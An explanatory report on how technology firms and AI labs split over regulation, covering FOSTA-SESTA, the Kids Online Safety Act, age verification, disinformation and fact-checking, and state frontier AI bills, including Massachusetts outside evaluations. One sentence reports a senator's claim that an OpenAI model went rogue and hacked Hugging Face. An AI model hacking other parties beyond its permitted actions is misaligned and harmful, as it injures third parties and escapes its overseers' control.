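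Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, endorsed the bill four days after its trade association did, so Facebook did not publicly break ranks. Google said it had nothing to add to the association's statement, according to The Verge (2017). The Verge suggested neither company wanted to fight a sex trafficking bill during the hearings on Russian interference. A year later, the New York Times reported that Facebook had backed the bill partly to win favour with senators. Facebook disputed this, saying Sandberg had thought supporting it was the right thing to do.

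Civil liberties groups still opposed the bill, though the ACLU (2017) acknowledged "meaningful improvements". EFF argued that the compromise had the same flaws as the original and that the association spoke for giant companies, not for the internet. Large companies can afford the moderators and lawyers that such a law requires, so the reversal may also have been a way to raise rivals' costs.

The House passed the combined bill 388 to 25 and the Senate 97 to 2, and President Trump signed it on 11 April 2018. Given those margins, it would probably have passed over the industry's objections. The association's main achievement was the narrower wording, which it won by being willing to change sides.

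### What the law did

Websites reacted before anyone enforced the law. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements two days after the Senate vote, saying it could not take the risk without jeopardising its other services. Federal authorities then used older statutes to seize Backpage on 6 April, five days before the law took effect, so most of the changes that followed could be due to the law, the seizure or both.

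*Sex Trafficking* (2021), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that by March 2021 federal prosecutors had used the new criminal offence in one case, brought in June 2020 against the owner of an advertising site. From 2014 to 2020, they had brought at least 11 cases against people who ran such platforms, nearly all under other laws, such as those on racketeering and money laundering. Officials told GAO that the law was still new and that the other laws worked. Under the new law, prosecutors had not sought restitution for victims, and no court had awarded civil damages.

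GAO also found that investigators' work had become harder. According to the passage The New Republic quoted, platforms had moved abroad and adopted complicated payment systems, and the trade had shifted towards social media. Unlike American sites, those hosted overseas may not answer subpoenas.

The law's supporters had promised tools for going after websites used for commercial sex, according to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021). Gretta Goodwin, the GAO director responsible for the review, told Filter in *Federal Watchdog* that it might be premature to call the law useless after three years. She noted that the new offence carries up to 25 years in prison, compared with 5 to 20 for the charges prosecutors usually bring. The law also helped some victims get into court. In 2021 the Texas Supreme Court let three women pursue trafficking claims against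 Facebook under state law, and cited FOSTA in explaining why Section 230 did not bar the claims.

Supporters also pointed to a steep fall in sex advertising. Representative Ann Wagner, who wrote the House bill, claimed a drop of nearly 90%. The Washington Post's fact-checker found in August 2018 that advertisements had fallen sharply after the Backpage seizure but had since recovered to about three-quarters of their earlier level. Fewer advertisements would not necessarily mean fewer trafficking victims, since most people who advertise sex are adults who have not been trafficked.

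Those adults may have become less safe. Online advertising let sex workers check a client's identity and references before meeting him. Brookings' *The Politics of Section 230 Reform* summarised studies suggesting that the law probably put them at greater risk, because some lost the sites they used and had to work on the street. Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf's *Erased* (2020), one of the most cited, surveyed 98 sex workers online and 38 who mostly worked on the street. About 72% of the online group said their finances had become less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients.

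These figures are weak evidence of how large the harm was. Blunt and Wolf worked with a sex workers' collective that opposed the law, and they recruited respondents through similar networks, so people the law had hurt were probably more likely to answer. They had no comparison group and could not separate the effects of the law from those of losing Backpage. But their findings agree with GAO's on where the trade went. On the available evidence, FOSTA-SESTA did little for trafficking victims and made work more dangerous for some sex workers.

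### Snap and the Kids Online Safety Act

The next big break concerned children. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which senators first introduced in 2022, would legally require platforms to take reasonable steps against certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders and compulsive use. This requirement is known as a "duty of care". The bill would cover design features such as endless scrolling, notifications and filters that alter a person's appearance, and would require protective default settings for minors.

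NetChoice, a trade association whose members included Snap, Meta and Google, opposed the Kids Online Safety Act. On 25 January 2024, Snap, the maker of Snapchat, became the first platform to endorse the bill. The Hill's *Snap endorses Kids Online Safety Act ahead of tech CEO hearing* reported that the endorsement came about a week before Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, was due to testify to the Senate about child safety. The political reform group Issue One welcomed the endorsement but said the timing was "no coincidence". Techdirt's *Snap Breaks Under Pressure, Supports Dangerous KOSA Bill* described the endorsement as surrender to Congress.

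Snap also had commercial reasons to support KOSA. Families were suing it over the deaths of teenagers who had bought pills from dealers on Snapchat, so it needed goodwill. KOSA's limits on endless feeds would probably have hurt its business less than Instagram's or TikTok's, because Snapchat opens on a camera and people use it largely to message friends.

Microsoft and X endorsed the bill within days of Snap. Accountable Tech (2024) then bought advertisements urging employees of Snap and X to get their companies out of NetChoice, because both were still funding its campaign against the bill. The bill had 64 Senate co-sponsors by mid-February, according to *Growing Momentum For The Kids Online Safety Act* (2024), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, and the Senate passed it in July by 91 votes to 3. Bereaved parents had lobbied for it for years, and Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal, who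 wrote it, had revised it to meet objections. Snap's endorsement made the industry look divided, but the bill had enough support to pass the Senate without it.

The bill died in the House. Speaker Mike Johnson said lawmakers had to be sure the duty of care would not "open the door for violations of free speech", according to The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*. Opponents feared platforms facing large fines would remove anything risky, including information for gay teenagers or advice on healthy eating. X helped the sponsors rewrite the text in December 2024 to address this objection, but House leaders still did not bring it to a vote. Meta had also helped derail the bill, according to Axios' *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety* (2026).

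By June 2026 the corporate supporters of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) included Microsoft, Apple, X, Snap, Pinterest and Meta, according to The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills*. Meta reportedly dropped its opposition as part of a deal that would have overridden state AI laws and required Apple's and Google's app stores to verify ages. A source told Godoy (2026), a Reuters reporter, that Meta had also offered to drop its opposition in exchange for immunity from child-harm lawsuits. Lawmakers gave no sign of accepting the immunity language. Fight for the Future's *Meta Latest Big Tech Company to Back KOSA* (2026) called Meta's reversal a bid to preempt state AI laws and a reason for the bill's sincere supporters to reconsider.

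The House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 to 117 on 29 June. It requires "reasonable policies" against certain harms instead of a duty of care, and lets states pass stricter laws, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA with the duty of care on 5 August. By then the chambers had moved closer on state laws and on what a platform must know about a user's age before it is liable, but they still disagreed on the duty of care. Blackburn called the House version "toothless". In the last days before the autumn recess, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA without a recorded vote, but Senator Rand Paul objected, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). As of that October report, the full Senate had not passed the bill, which will lapse if Congress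 does not finish it before the session ends in January.

Lawsuits have so far done more for user safety than the endorsements. On 26 August 2026, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion and agreed to protections for teenagers, age verification and an outside auditor (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A Meta official told reporters that a statute would have been better because it could "immediately bind all of our competitors to the same rules". This is a fair point, since the settlement does not cover children on other apps. But a company that already has to pay for protections might also start to favour a law because its competitors would then have to pay for them too.

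### Who should check a user's age?

A platform can't protect minors without knowing which users are minors, and checking ages is expensive and unpopular. Since 2025, companies have split over who should do it. Meta, Snap and X jointly praised Utah when it became the first state to require app stores to check ages. Pinterest has endorsed a federal version, as Feiner reported in The Verge. Apple and Google, which run the two main app stores, have resisted. Each side represents a bloc of companies with the same commercial interest, so neither is a lone dissenter.

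Under the Utah model, the app store verifies a person's age bracket when they open an account and links a child's account to a parent's. It must get the parent's consent before the child downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase, and tell the app's developer the user's age bracket. The federal App Store Accountability Act takes the same approach. Fortune (2026) reported that it cleared a House committee by 26 votes to 23 in March 2026, amid doubts about whether it was constitutional. A federal judge had blocked Texas's version in December 2025. A separate House bill to make stores send "age signals" was not included in the KIDS Act.

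This model moves most of the burden to Apple and Google. They would have to verify customers, store or process proof of age, answer parents' complaints and take the blame for mistakes. Meta would receive the result without adding a document check to Instagram's sign-up, where each extra step causes some people to give up. Its rivals' users would go through the same check, so Meta would not lose teenagers to a laxer app. Meta would still bear some of the burden, because it would find it hard to claim ignorance after receiving a signal that a user is 12.

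The rules Apple and Google prefer put the cost of age verification back on platforms. Apple argues that stores should not have to collect sensitive documents from everyone, including people who only want a weather app. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, urged House members to let parents state a child's age when they create the account, without the store checking documents, according to The Verge. Google accused Meta of trying to offload its responsibility for children. If stores pass on only what parents tell them, a platform that must be certain of a user's age has to verify it, pay for doing so, and deal with the users who object.

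Each side is right about the weakness in the other's proposal. A child can avoid an app store's age check by using Instagram in a web browser or on an adult's phone, and an app can use behaviour data to catch some children who lied to the store. But if every app checks ages itself, families have to give identity documents or face scans to many companies, and small developers have to pay for systems that Meta can easily afford. Combining a store check with further checks by the riskiest apps would probably protect children better than either alone, though it would collect the most data about adults.

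### Twitter leaves the European disinformation code

The European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation began in 2018 as a set of voluntary commitments. In June 2022, Twitter, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok signed a new version with 44 commitments. These included stopping disinformation from earning advertising money, working with fact-checkers, giving researchers data and publishing regular reports. Elon Musk bought Twitter that October and dismissed most of its staff. In May 2023 Twitter withdrew from the code while its main rivals stayed, a clear break toward looser rules. Withdrawing saved the company the cost of the reports and programmes, and it suited Musk's view that platforms had been suppressing lawful speech.

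That September the technology firm TrustLab published a study for the code's signatories, based on posts in Spain, Poland and Slovakia. Researchers searched six large platforms for topics prone to disinformation. X had the highest share of disinformation among the posts they found, and YouTube had the lowest. TrustLab had no earlier measurement for comparison, so its study cannot show that leaving the code made X worse. Other evidence suggests that the decline started before X left. Hickey and colleagues, in a 2025 study in *PLOS ONE*, found that the weekly rate of hate speech on X was about 50% higher in the months after Musk bought the company than before, and most of those months came before X left the code. Hate speech and disinformation are different problems, but Musk had cut the staff who dealt with both.

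After leaving the code, X was still bound by the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks, including disinformation. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for misleading users with its paid blue checkmarks, keeping an inadequate record of its advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. The code had also covered advertising records and researchers' access, so the law still held X to some of the commitments it had dropped. The fine did not cover disinformation, which the Commission was still investigating separately.

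The companies that stayed did not keep all their promises either. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin research group, found in early 2025 that the large platforms had cut the number of measures they subscribed to under the code by 31%. Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube.

### Meta ends fact-checking in the United States

Meta had paid independent organisations to check posts on Facebook since December 2016. When a checker rated a post false, Meta labelled it and showed it to fewer people. On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end this in the United States and rely instead on notes written by users, as X does. It also relaxed its rules on hateful speech and stopped using automated systems to search for less serious violations. No joint text covered fact-checking in the United States, so Meta broke with a common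 practice more than with a joint position.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that fact-checkers had been politically biased and that moderation had removed too much legitimate speech. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals it made in December 2024 might have been mistakes. The announcement came two weeks before the inauguration of Donald Trump, who had long accused Meta of censorship. The Federal Trade Commission has since pushed in the same direction, opening an inquiry in February 2025 into whether platforms had unlawfully censored users.

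By Meta's own figures, mistaken enforcement in the United States fell by about half in early 2025 compared with the previous quarter, which benefited people whose posts Meta would otherwise have removed. But over the same period, the share of views on Facebook that included bullying or harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and the share that included violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. These are small increases in small shares, but Facebook has billions of users. The changes reflect looser enforcement more than the end of fact-checking, and Meta's reports do not include the number of false posts people see.

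Experiments suggest that fact-checkers' labels worked. Cameron Martel and David Rand reported in 2024 that the labels reduced belief in false headlines by about 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. They also worked, though less well, on people who distrusted fact-checkers. User-written notes can work too. Slaughter and colleagues found in 2025 that reposts of a misleading post on X fell by 46% after a note appeared. But notes often appear after most people have seen the post, and both X and Meta show a note only if contributors who usually disagree rate it helpful.

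Few notes on Meta have passed that test. In September 2025 Meta reported that contributors had written about 15,000 notes and that it had published 6% of them, or roughly 900. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, had submitted 65 notes over several months, and Meta published three. Meta has since let people request notes and rate them more easily, but so few published notes cannot have replaced the labels that fact-checkers applied. Outside the United States, Meta initially kept its fact-checkers.

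## Which state AI laws have divided the frontier labs?

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI safety, so the labs have fought mainly over state bills. The bills that divided them came from California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. Nearly all concern catastrophic risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of the bills by the think tank CSIS, reports that American bills define such risk as more than 50 or 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Their requirements have grown quickly. California and New York required labs in 2025 to publish their precautions, and Illinois added a yearly audit in 2026. Massachusetts may now require outside experts to judge how dangerous the models are. OpenAI and Anthropic both came to accept publication and audits, but they disagree about the Massachusetts bill.

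### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer meant to train such a model. Penalties for harm would have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for a repeat offence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that followed.

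Wiener presented this as holding labs to the safety testing that several had promised at the White House in 2023. "We're simply asking them to do the testing they've agreed to do," he said in an interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). But a duty that an attorney general can enforce constrains a lab more than a promise the lab interprets for itself. Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and Chamber of Progress. Meta was especially worried that developers of open-weight models might be held responsible for what others did with models the developers could no longer control.

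Anthropic took a position between the sponsors and the opponents. On 23 July 2024 it sent the legislature a "support if amended" letter, meaning it would not back the bill unless legislators changed it. It mainly objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, so a state agency that prescribed them might choose the wrong ones. Anthropic wanted the state to punish labs for catastrophes, for failing to publish a safety plan and for lying about the plan. Courts would consider the plan's quality when deciding whether a lab had taken reasonable care. Anthropic also asked legislators to drop both a proposed agency called the Frontier Model Division and the checks on computing customers.

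Wiener accepted much of this in mid-August. Under the amended bill, the attorney general could seek penalties for poor safety practices only if a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Labs would have to take "reasonable care" rather than provide the stricter "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, and would no longer have to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. A smaller Board of Frontier Models replaced the planned agency. The bill still required audits and checks on computing customers.

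On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". He said the company was not certain of this, and he did not formally endorse the bill. Anthropic therefore ended up on the stricter side of its industry, but only after helping to loosen the bill. How much protection the public lost depends on whether penalties before a disaster would have prevented one, and nobody had evidence either way.

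OpenAI opposed the bill the same day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier safety, and that the bill would slow innovation and push engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so moving headquarters would not avoid it. Elon Musk, who owns the lab xAI, posted on 26 August that California should probably pass the bill. This was a plainer break with the industry than Anthropic's letter, and the law would have covered xAI too. But Musk was suing OpenAI at the time and may have been happy to see a competitor slowed down.

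The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. OpenAI got the result it wanted, but Newsom rejected its main argument, writing in his veto message that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He feared it would give the public a false sense of security.

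### SB 53 and what legislators cut from it

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts how California should regulate frontier models. In their June 2025 report, they emphasised transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener then expanded SB 53, which had dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, to follow their advice.

In its final form, SB 53 requires labs with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on the risks of each new frontier model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. It does not set a minimum standard for the framework, so a lab can comply by publishing weak precautions and following them.

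Anthropic was the only leading lab to back SB 53, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic pushes states to compete on ever-tougher AI safety rules* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting. OpenAI did not attack the bill by name. In August 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to count a lab as compliant with state rules if it signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane argued in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025) that these frameworks allowed tests no state could do, such as those that depend on sensitive information and national security expertise. The proposal was weak because a federal agreement is voluntary and California could not have enforced it. The final bill adopted a narrower version of the idea, which lets California's emergency services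 office accept federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own if they are at least as strict.

Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association opposed SB 53 outright. TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it further. They complained that the bill could impose a $1 million fine for a paperwork error, and they wanted 60 days to correct violations. They also argued that a revenue threshold would miss small companies with dangerous models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Their point about risk was reasonable, but legislators had raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet the opposition's concerns.

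That change was one of many. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote on 11 September 2025 that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". By its account they had:

- dropped the yearly independent audits that would have started in 2030;
- raised the revenue threshold and excluded models below the computing threshold;
- taken away the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers, leaving a state department to make recommendations instead;
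- narrowed several definitions, and exempted lawful federal activity, losses in share value and information that is already public;
- simplified the disclosures and applied the full safety framework only to large developers;
- limited certain kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm;
- excused false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
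- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- barred local governments from regulating frontier models; and
- replaced public reports on the risks of models that labs use internally with confidential summaries for the state.

At least one change, however, broadened the definition of a catastrophe. The July bill set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 100 people, and the September bill lowered it to more than 50.

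Anthropic endorsed the bill after all the cuts listed above had been made. They were in the text of 5 September, and Anthropic announced its endorsement on 8 September. The dates don't show whether it had privately asked for any of them. A July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that the committee had added the audits on 16 July and delayed them until 2030 so that the young auditing industry could grow. Anthropic's letter of support did not mention the loss of the audits, and it praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

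The endorsement required little change from Anthropic, which wrote in its letter that the law would formalise what it and many rivals already did. But the company also made a serious argument that, without a law, competition could push labs to cut back their safety work and publish less about it. Both the public and a lab that intends to keep publishing its risk assessments benefit if the lab's rivals must keep publishing theirs too. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

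### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. The bill covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train advanced models, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. It would have required labs to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

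At first no leading lab endorsed New York's RAISE Act. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had not taken a position, but he worried about the bill's effect on smaller companies. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, called the bill unworkable and later paid for advertisements against it. Some critics predicted that labs would withhold their best models from New York. Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored the bill, answered in TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* that they had no economic reason to do so. New York has the third-largest economy of any state, so leaving would probably cost a lab far more than complying.

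Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating a much narrower version, modelled largely on SB 53. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and no longer bans the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. The final version kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, so New York's rule is still stricter than California's. The Act takes effect in January 2027.

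Both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the result. Lehane counted it as a success for what he calls "reverse federalism", a plan to have large states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard, according to POLITICO's *The next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. The outcome fits a pattern CSIS found across the states, in which the strictest bills stalled and more moderate ones became law. It seems that both California and New York had to accept a narrower law to get one at all, though a governor who had held out for more might have got it.

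### Illinois: a liability shield and an audit law

Illinois considered two very different bills in 2026. SB 3444 would have protected frontier model developers from liability for critical harms, such as the deaths of 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied only if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

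OpenAI supported SB 3444, saying it focused on serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology, and would help avoid a patchwork of state rules. There is a case for limiting liability, because a company that might owe unlimited damages for a stranger's crime could hold back useful models and might be unable to buy insurance. But the bill would have left victims without compensation when a developer was careless but not reckless. It would also have weakened labs' financial incentive to take precautions beyond those in their reports.

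Anthropic opposed SB 3444's liability shield because it did not think publishing reports should excuse a company from responsibility for a disaster. Its opposition is better evidence of conviction than its support for SB 53, because the shield would have protected Anthropic too. OpenAI did not break ranks over the bill, because the labs had no joint position on liability. The bill has not become law.

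The labs agreed on the other bill, SB 315, which Illinois enacted in July. It combines the transparency rules of California and New York with a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028, of whether a lab follows its own safety policies. Terms.Law (2026), a legal news site, reported that labs must disclose incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the risk is imminent, and that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

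Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* took the two labs' endorsements as a sign that neither expected the law to be onerous. That is probably right, since an auditor will give a clean report to a lab that has kept to a lenient policy. Even so, Illinois adopted the kind of check that California had dropped from SB 53 ten months earlier and set it to begin two years sooner, with OpenAI's support.

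### Massachusetts and outside evaluation

OpenAI wanted other states to copy Illinois, while Anthropic wanted them to go further. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local policy, told WIRED that the most powerful systems now needed more than transparency rules and self-reporting. The disagreement extended to Massachusetts, where the legislature was working on an economic development bill. The House passed its version 148 to 2 on 8 July 2026, without any rules for frontier AI. The Senate added such rules to its own version and passed it just after midnight on 24 July, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

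An amendment that senators took up on 23 July contains the part that divided the labs. Under the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), outside oversight of a large developer would work as follows:

1. The developer publishes a report on the catastrophic risks of its models and renews it at least every 180 days. The report covers models that it uses only internally if they are materially more capable than the ones it has released.
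2. At least once every 120 days, a third party evaluates each type of catastrophic risk for itself. It considers what the models can do, how someone could misuse them and how well the safeguards work. It also assesses how far the models could automate AI research.
3. The evaluator reviews the developer's risk report and states whether it disagrees with any of the conclusions. To do this, it gets access to unredacted documents and to the developer's most capable models.
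4. The evaluator publishes its findings within 30 days of giving them to the developer, with redactions for trade secrets and security.
5. Once a year, an auditor separately checks whether the developer has complied with the law's other safety requirements, much as in Illinois.

CommonWealth Beacon's *House speaker foretells Senate tax swerve* said the Senate plan would only create a commission to study outside audits. But the amendment would require both the audits and the evaluations. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, also reported that the Senate had passed a requirement for reviews every 120 days.

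Illinois's auditors will check whether a lab does what it promised. Evaluators in Massachusetts would assess whether the model itself is dangerous, and could therefore expose a policy that is too weak as well as one the lab has broken. Massachusetts could not use their findings to halt development, so the pressure on a lab would come from publicity, customers and investors.

The evaluators' independence is a weak point. The amendment forbids them to depend financially on the developer, but lets the developer choose and pay them unless the state finds other funding. A developer may not tie the fee to the result, though it could decline to rehire a harsh evaluator. The attorney general would have to set qualifications, explore licensing and look for public or pooled funding, which might reduce this problem over time.

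Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", Ryan reported. The advocacy groups Encode and Secure AI Project also support it, while OpenAI and Google oppose it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic clearly split from its peers by backing stricter rules, although the companies opposing it lobbied separately rather than through a joint letter. During the debate, Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI rules, told senators that an OpenAI model had gone rogue and hacked another AI company the day before. PYMNTS identified the target as Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

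### OpenAI's case for uniform rules

OpenAI supports some outside checks. It backed the audits in Illinois and recommended something similar in letters to Massachusetts lawmakers in August. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) argues that if states copy one another, a lab can build one compliance system and improve it, regulators can learn from each other, and Congress can turn the shared text into a national law. If each state adds its own requirements, it argues, staff who could be working on safety spend their time on overlapping reports. "Inconsistency doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion," OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, told Ryan.

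This argument has merit, because a lab releases essentially the same model in every state and fifty separate evaluations would mostly repeat one another. Evaluators are also scarce. In 2025, California's legislators thought yearly audits should wait until 2030 so that enough auditors could be trained. Massachusetts could require harder work several times a year from as early as 2027. Fowler compared Illinois's audit to a yearly car inspection, and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

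The laws so far mostly add to each other instead of conflicting. A lab that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and one that passes a Massachusetts evaluation has done much of the work for an Illinois audit. The evaluation rule would apply only to large developers, so it would not burden start-ups directly. Uniformity would also slow safety regulation, because no state could respond to new evidence until the others were ready to follow. Under OpenAI's plan, states would agree first and Congress would then preempt them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The standard the states settle on could therefore last a long time.

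OpenAI's second argument concerns cyber defence. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so defenders benefit from getting it early enough to repair their systems before criminals have something comparable. OpenAI says the reviews would slow the release of such models. A delay of even a few weeks could leave hospitals or power companies exposed to attacks they might otherwise have prevented. Lehane wants federal experts to test the models because those experts have access to classified information, and wants trusted defenders to receive the models quickly.

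However, the amendment does not require an evaluation before a release. A lab could launch a model the day after one review and wait up to 120 days for the next. Any delay would be indirect, for example if engineers preparing a launch also had to answer an evaluator's questions, or if lawyers advised waiting for a favourable report. Such delays are plausible, but OpenAI has not published an estimate of them. Its point about expertise is stronger, because private evaluators would usually lack classified information and a state attorney general's office has little experience in judging who is competent to test for biological or cyber risks. Massachusetts could reduce both problems by accepting a suitable federal evaluation in place of its own.

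Both companies also have commercial reasons for their positions. OpenAI would avoid extra work and the embarrassment of an outsider publicly disputing its risk assessments. Anthropic had already promised, in the February 2026 version of its safety framework, to publish regular risk reports, so that part of the law would require less new work from it than from rivals that had not. The requirement could raise those rivals' costs, although Anthropic would face the same evaluations.

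Anthropic's employees have also made political donations in Massachusetts. In August they gave nearly $10,000 to House Speaker Ron Mariano and about $9,000 to Aaron Michlewitz, who chairs the House Ways and Means Committee, according to NewBostonPost's *Anthropic Employees Give Ron Mariano Nearly $10,000* (2026). *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) reported that their donations to candidates and political committees in the state had passed $64,000 by late October. The sums are small and came from individuals, not the company. But Michlewitz is one of the six legislators negotiating the final bill, so the gifts deserve the same scrutiny as those from any other industry.

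### Where the Massachusetts bill stands

The House and Senate passed different versions, so on 30 July each chamber appointed three negotiators, Finegold and Michlewitz among them. The talks were still going on as of 3 December, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). Michlewitz said that lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills then in negotiation, while his Senate counterpart, Michael Rodrigues, was optimistic. The House majority leader, Michael Moran, had said in November that he did not expect every bill to get through, according to *Lower your expectations* (Lisinski, 2026).

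Any bill left unfinished when the session ends on 5 January 2027 will expire. The negotiators could also save the economic development bill by dropping the AI rules, which would be the easiest way to settle that disagreement with the House. If the rules survive, Governor Maura Healey would still have to agree to them. She left such rules out of her original proposal and is trying to attract AI companies to the state.

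| Bill | Main provision | In favour | Against | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Safety protocols, audits and penalties for harm | Musk, owner of xAI; Anthropic leaned in favour after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta; TechNet, CCIA, Chamber of Progress | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Anthropic | Chamber of Progress and others; TechNet and CCIA unless amended. OpenAI asked for other routes to compliance | In force since January 2026, without audits |
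| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Published safety plans and 72-hour incident reports | Anthropic and OpenAI supported the narrowed law | AI Alliance | Hochul signed a narrowed version; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Shield from liability for critical harms | OpenAI | Anthropic | Not law |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Transparency rules and yearly compliance audits | OpenAI, Anthropic | – | Enacted in July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
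| Massachusetts Senate provision (2026) | Outside evaluation of catastrophic risk every 120 days | Anthropic | OpenAI, Google | In negotiation; expires if not passed by 5 January 2027 |

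## Which national AI policy fights have split the labs?

Congress can preempt state laws on frontier AI, and since 2025 the labs have argued in Washington mainly about whether it should and what federal rules should replace them. Anthropic opposed preemption in 2025, when those in favor offered no federal rules in exchange. In 2026 it wrote a federal bill that would preempt state laws, and safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than one already before the House.

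### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version instead made states choose between such laws and a share of federal broadband money. Republicans put the clause in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority rather than the 60 votes most legislation needs. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, the moratorium would have blocked most AI laws in any state it applied to.

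Supporters of the moratorium wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules that would be expensive to follow. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* noted that American legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the first five months of 2025, nearly all in the states. That number overstates the burden, since most bills never become law and many concern narrow matters such as faked images of election candidates.

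Much of the industry supported the moratorium. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has large investments in AI, backed it too. In March, OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

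Anthropic publicly broke with them. Amodei wrote in the New York Times on 5 June that the moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument" and would "tie the hands of state legislators" without a national plan, as quoted in The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. He called the motives behind it understandable. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025) reported that he wanted the White House and Congress to write a federal transparency standard instead. Amodei accepted that such a standard could supersede state laws, so he objected to preemption only when no federal standard would replace them.

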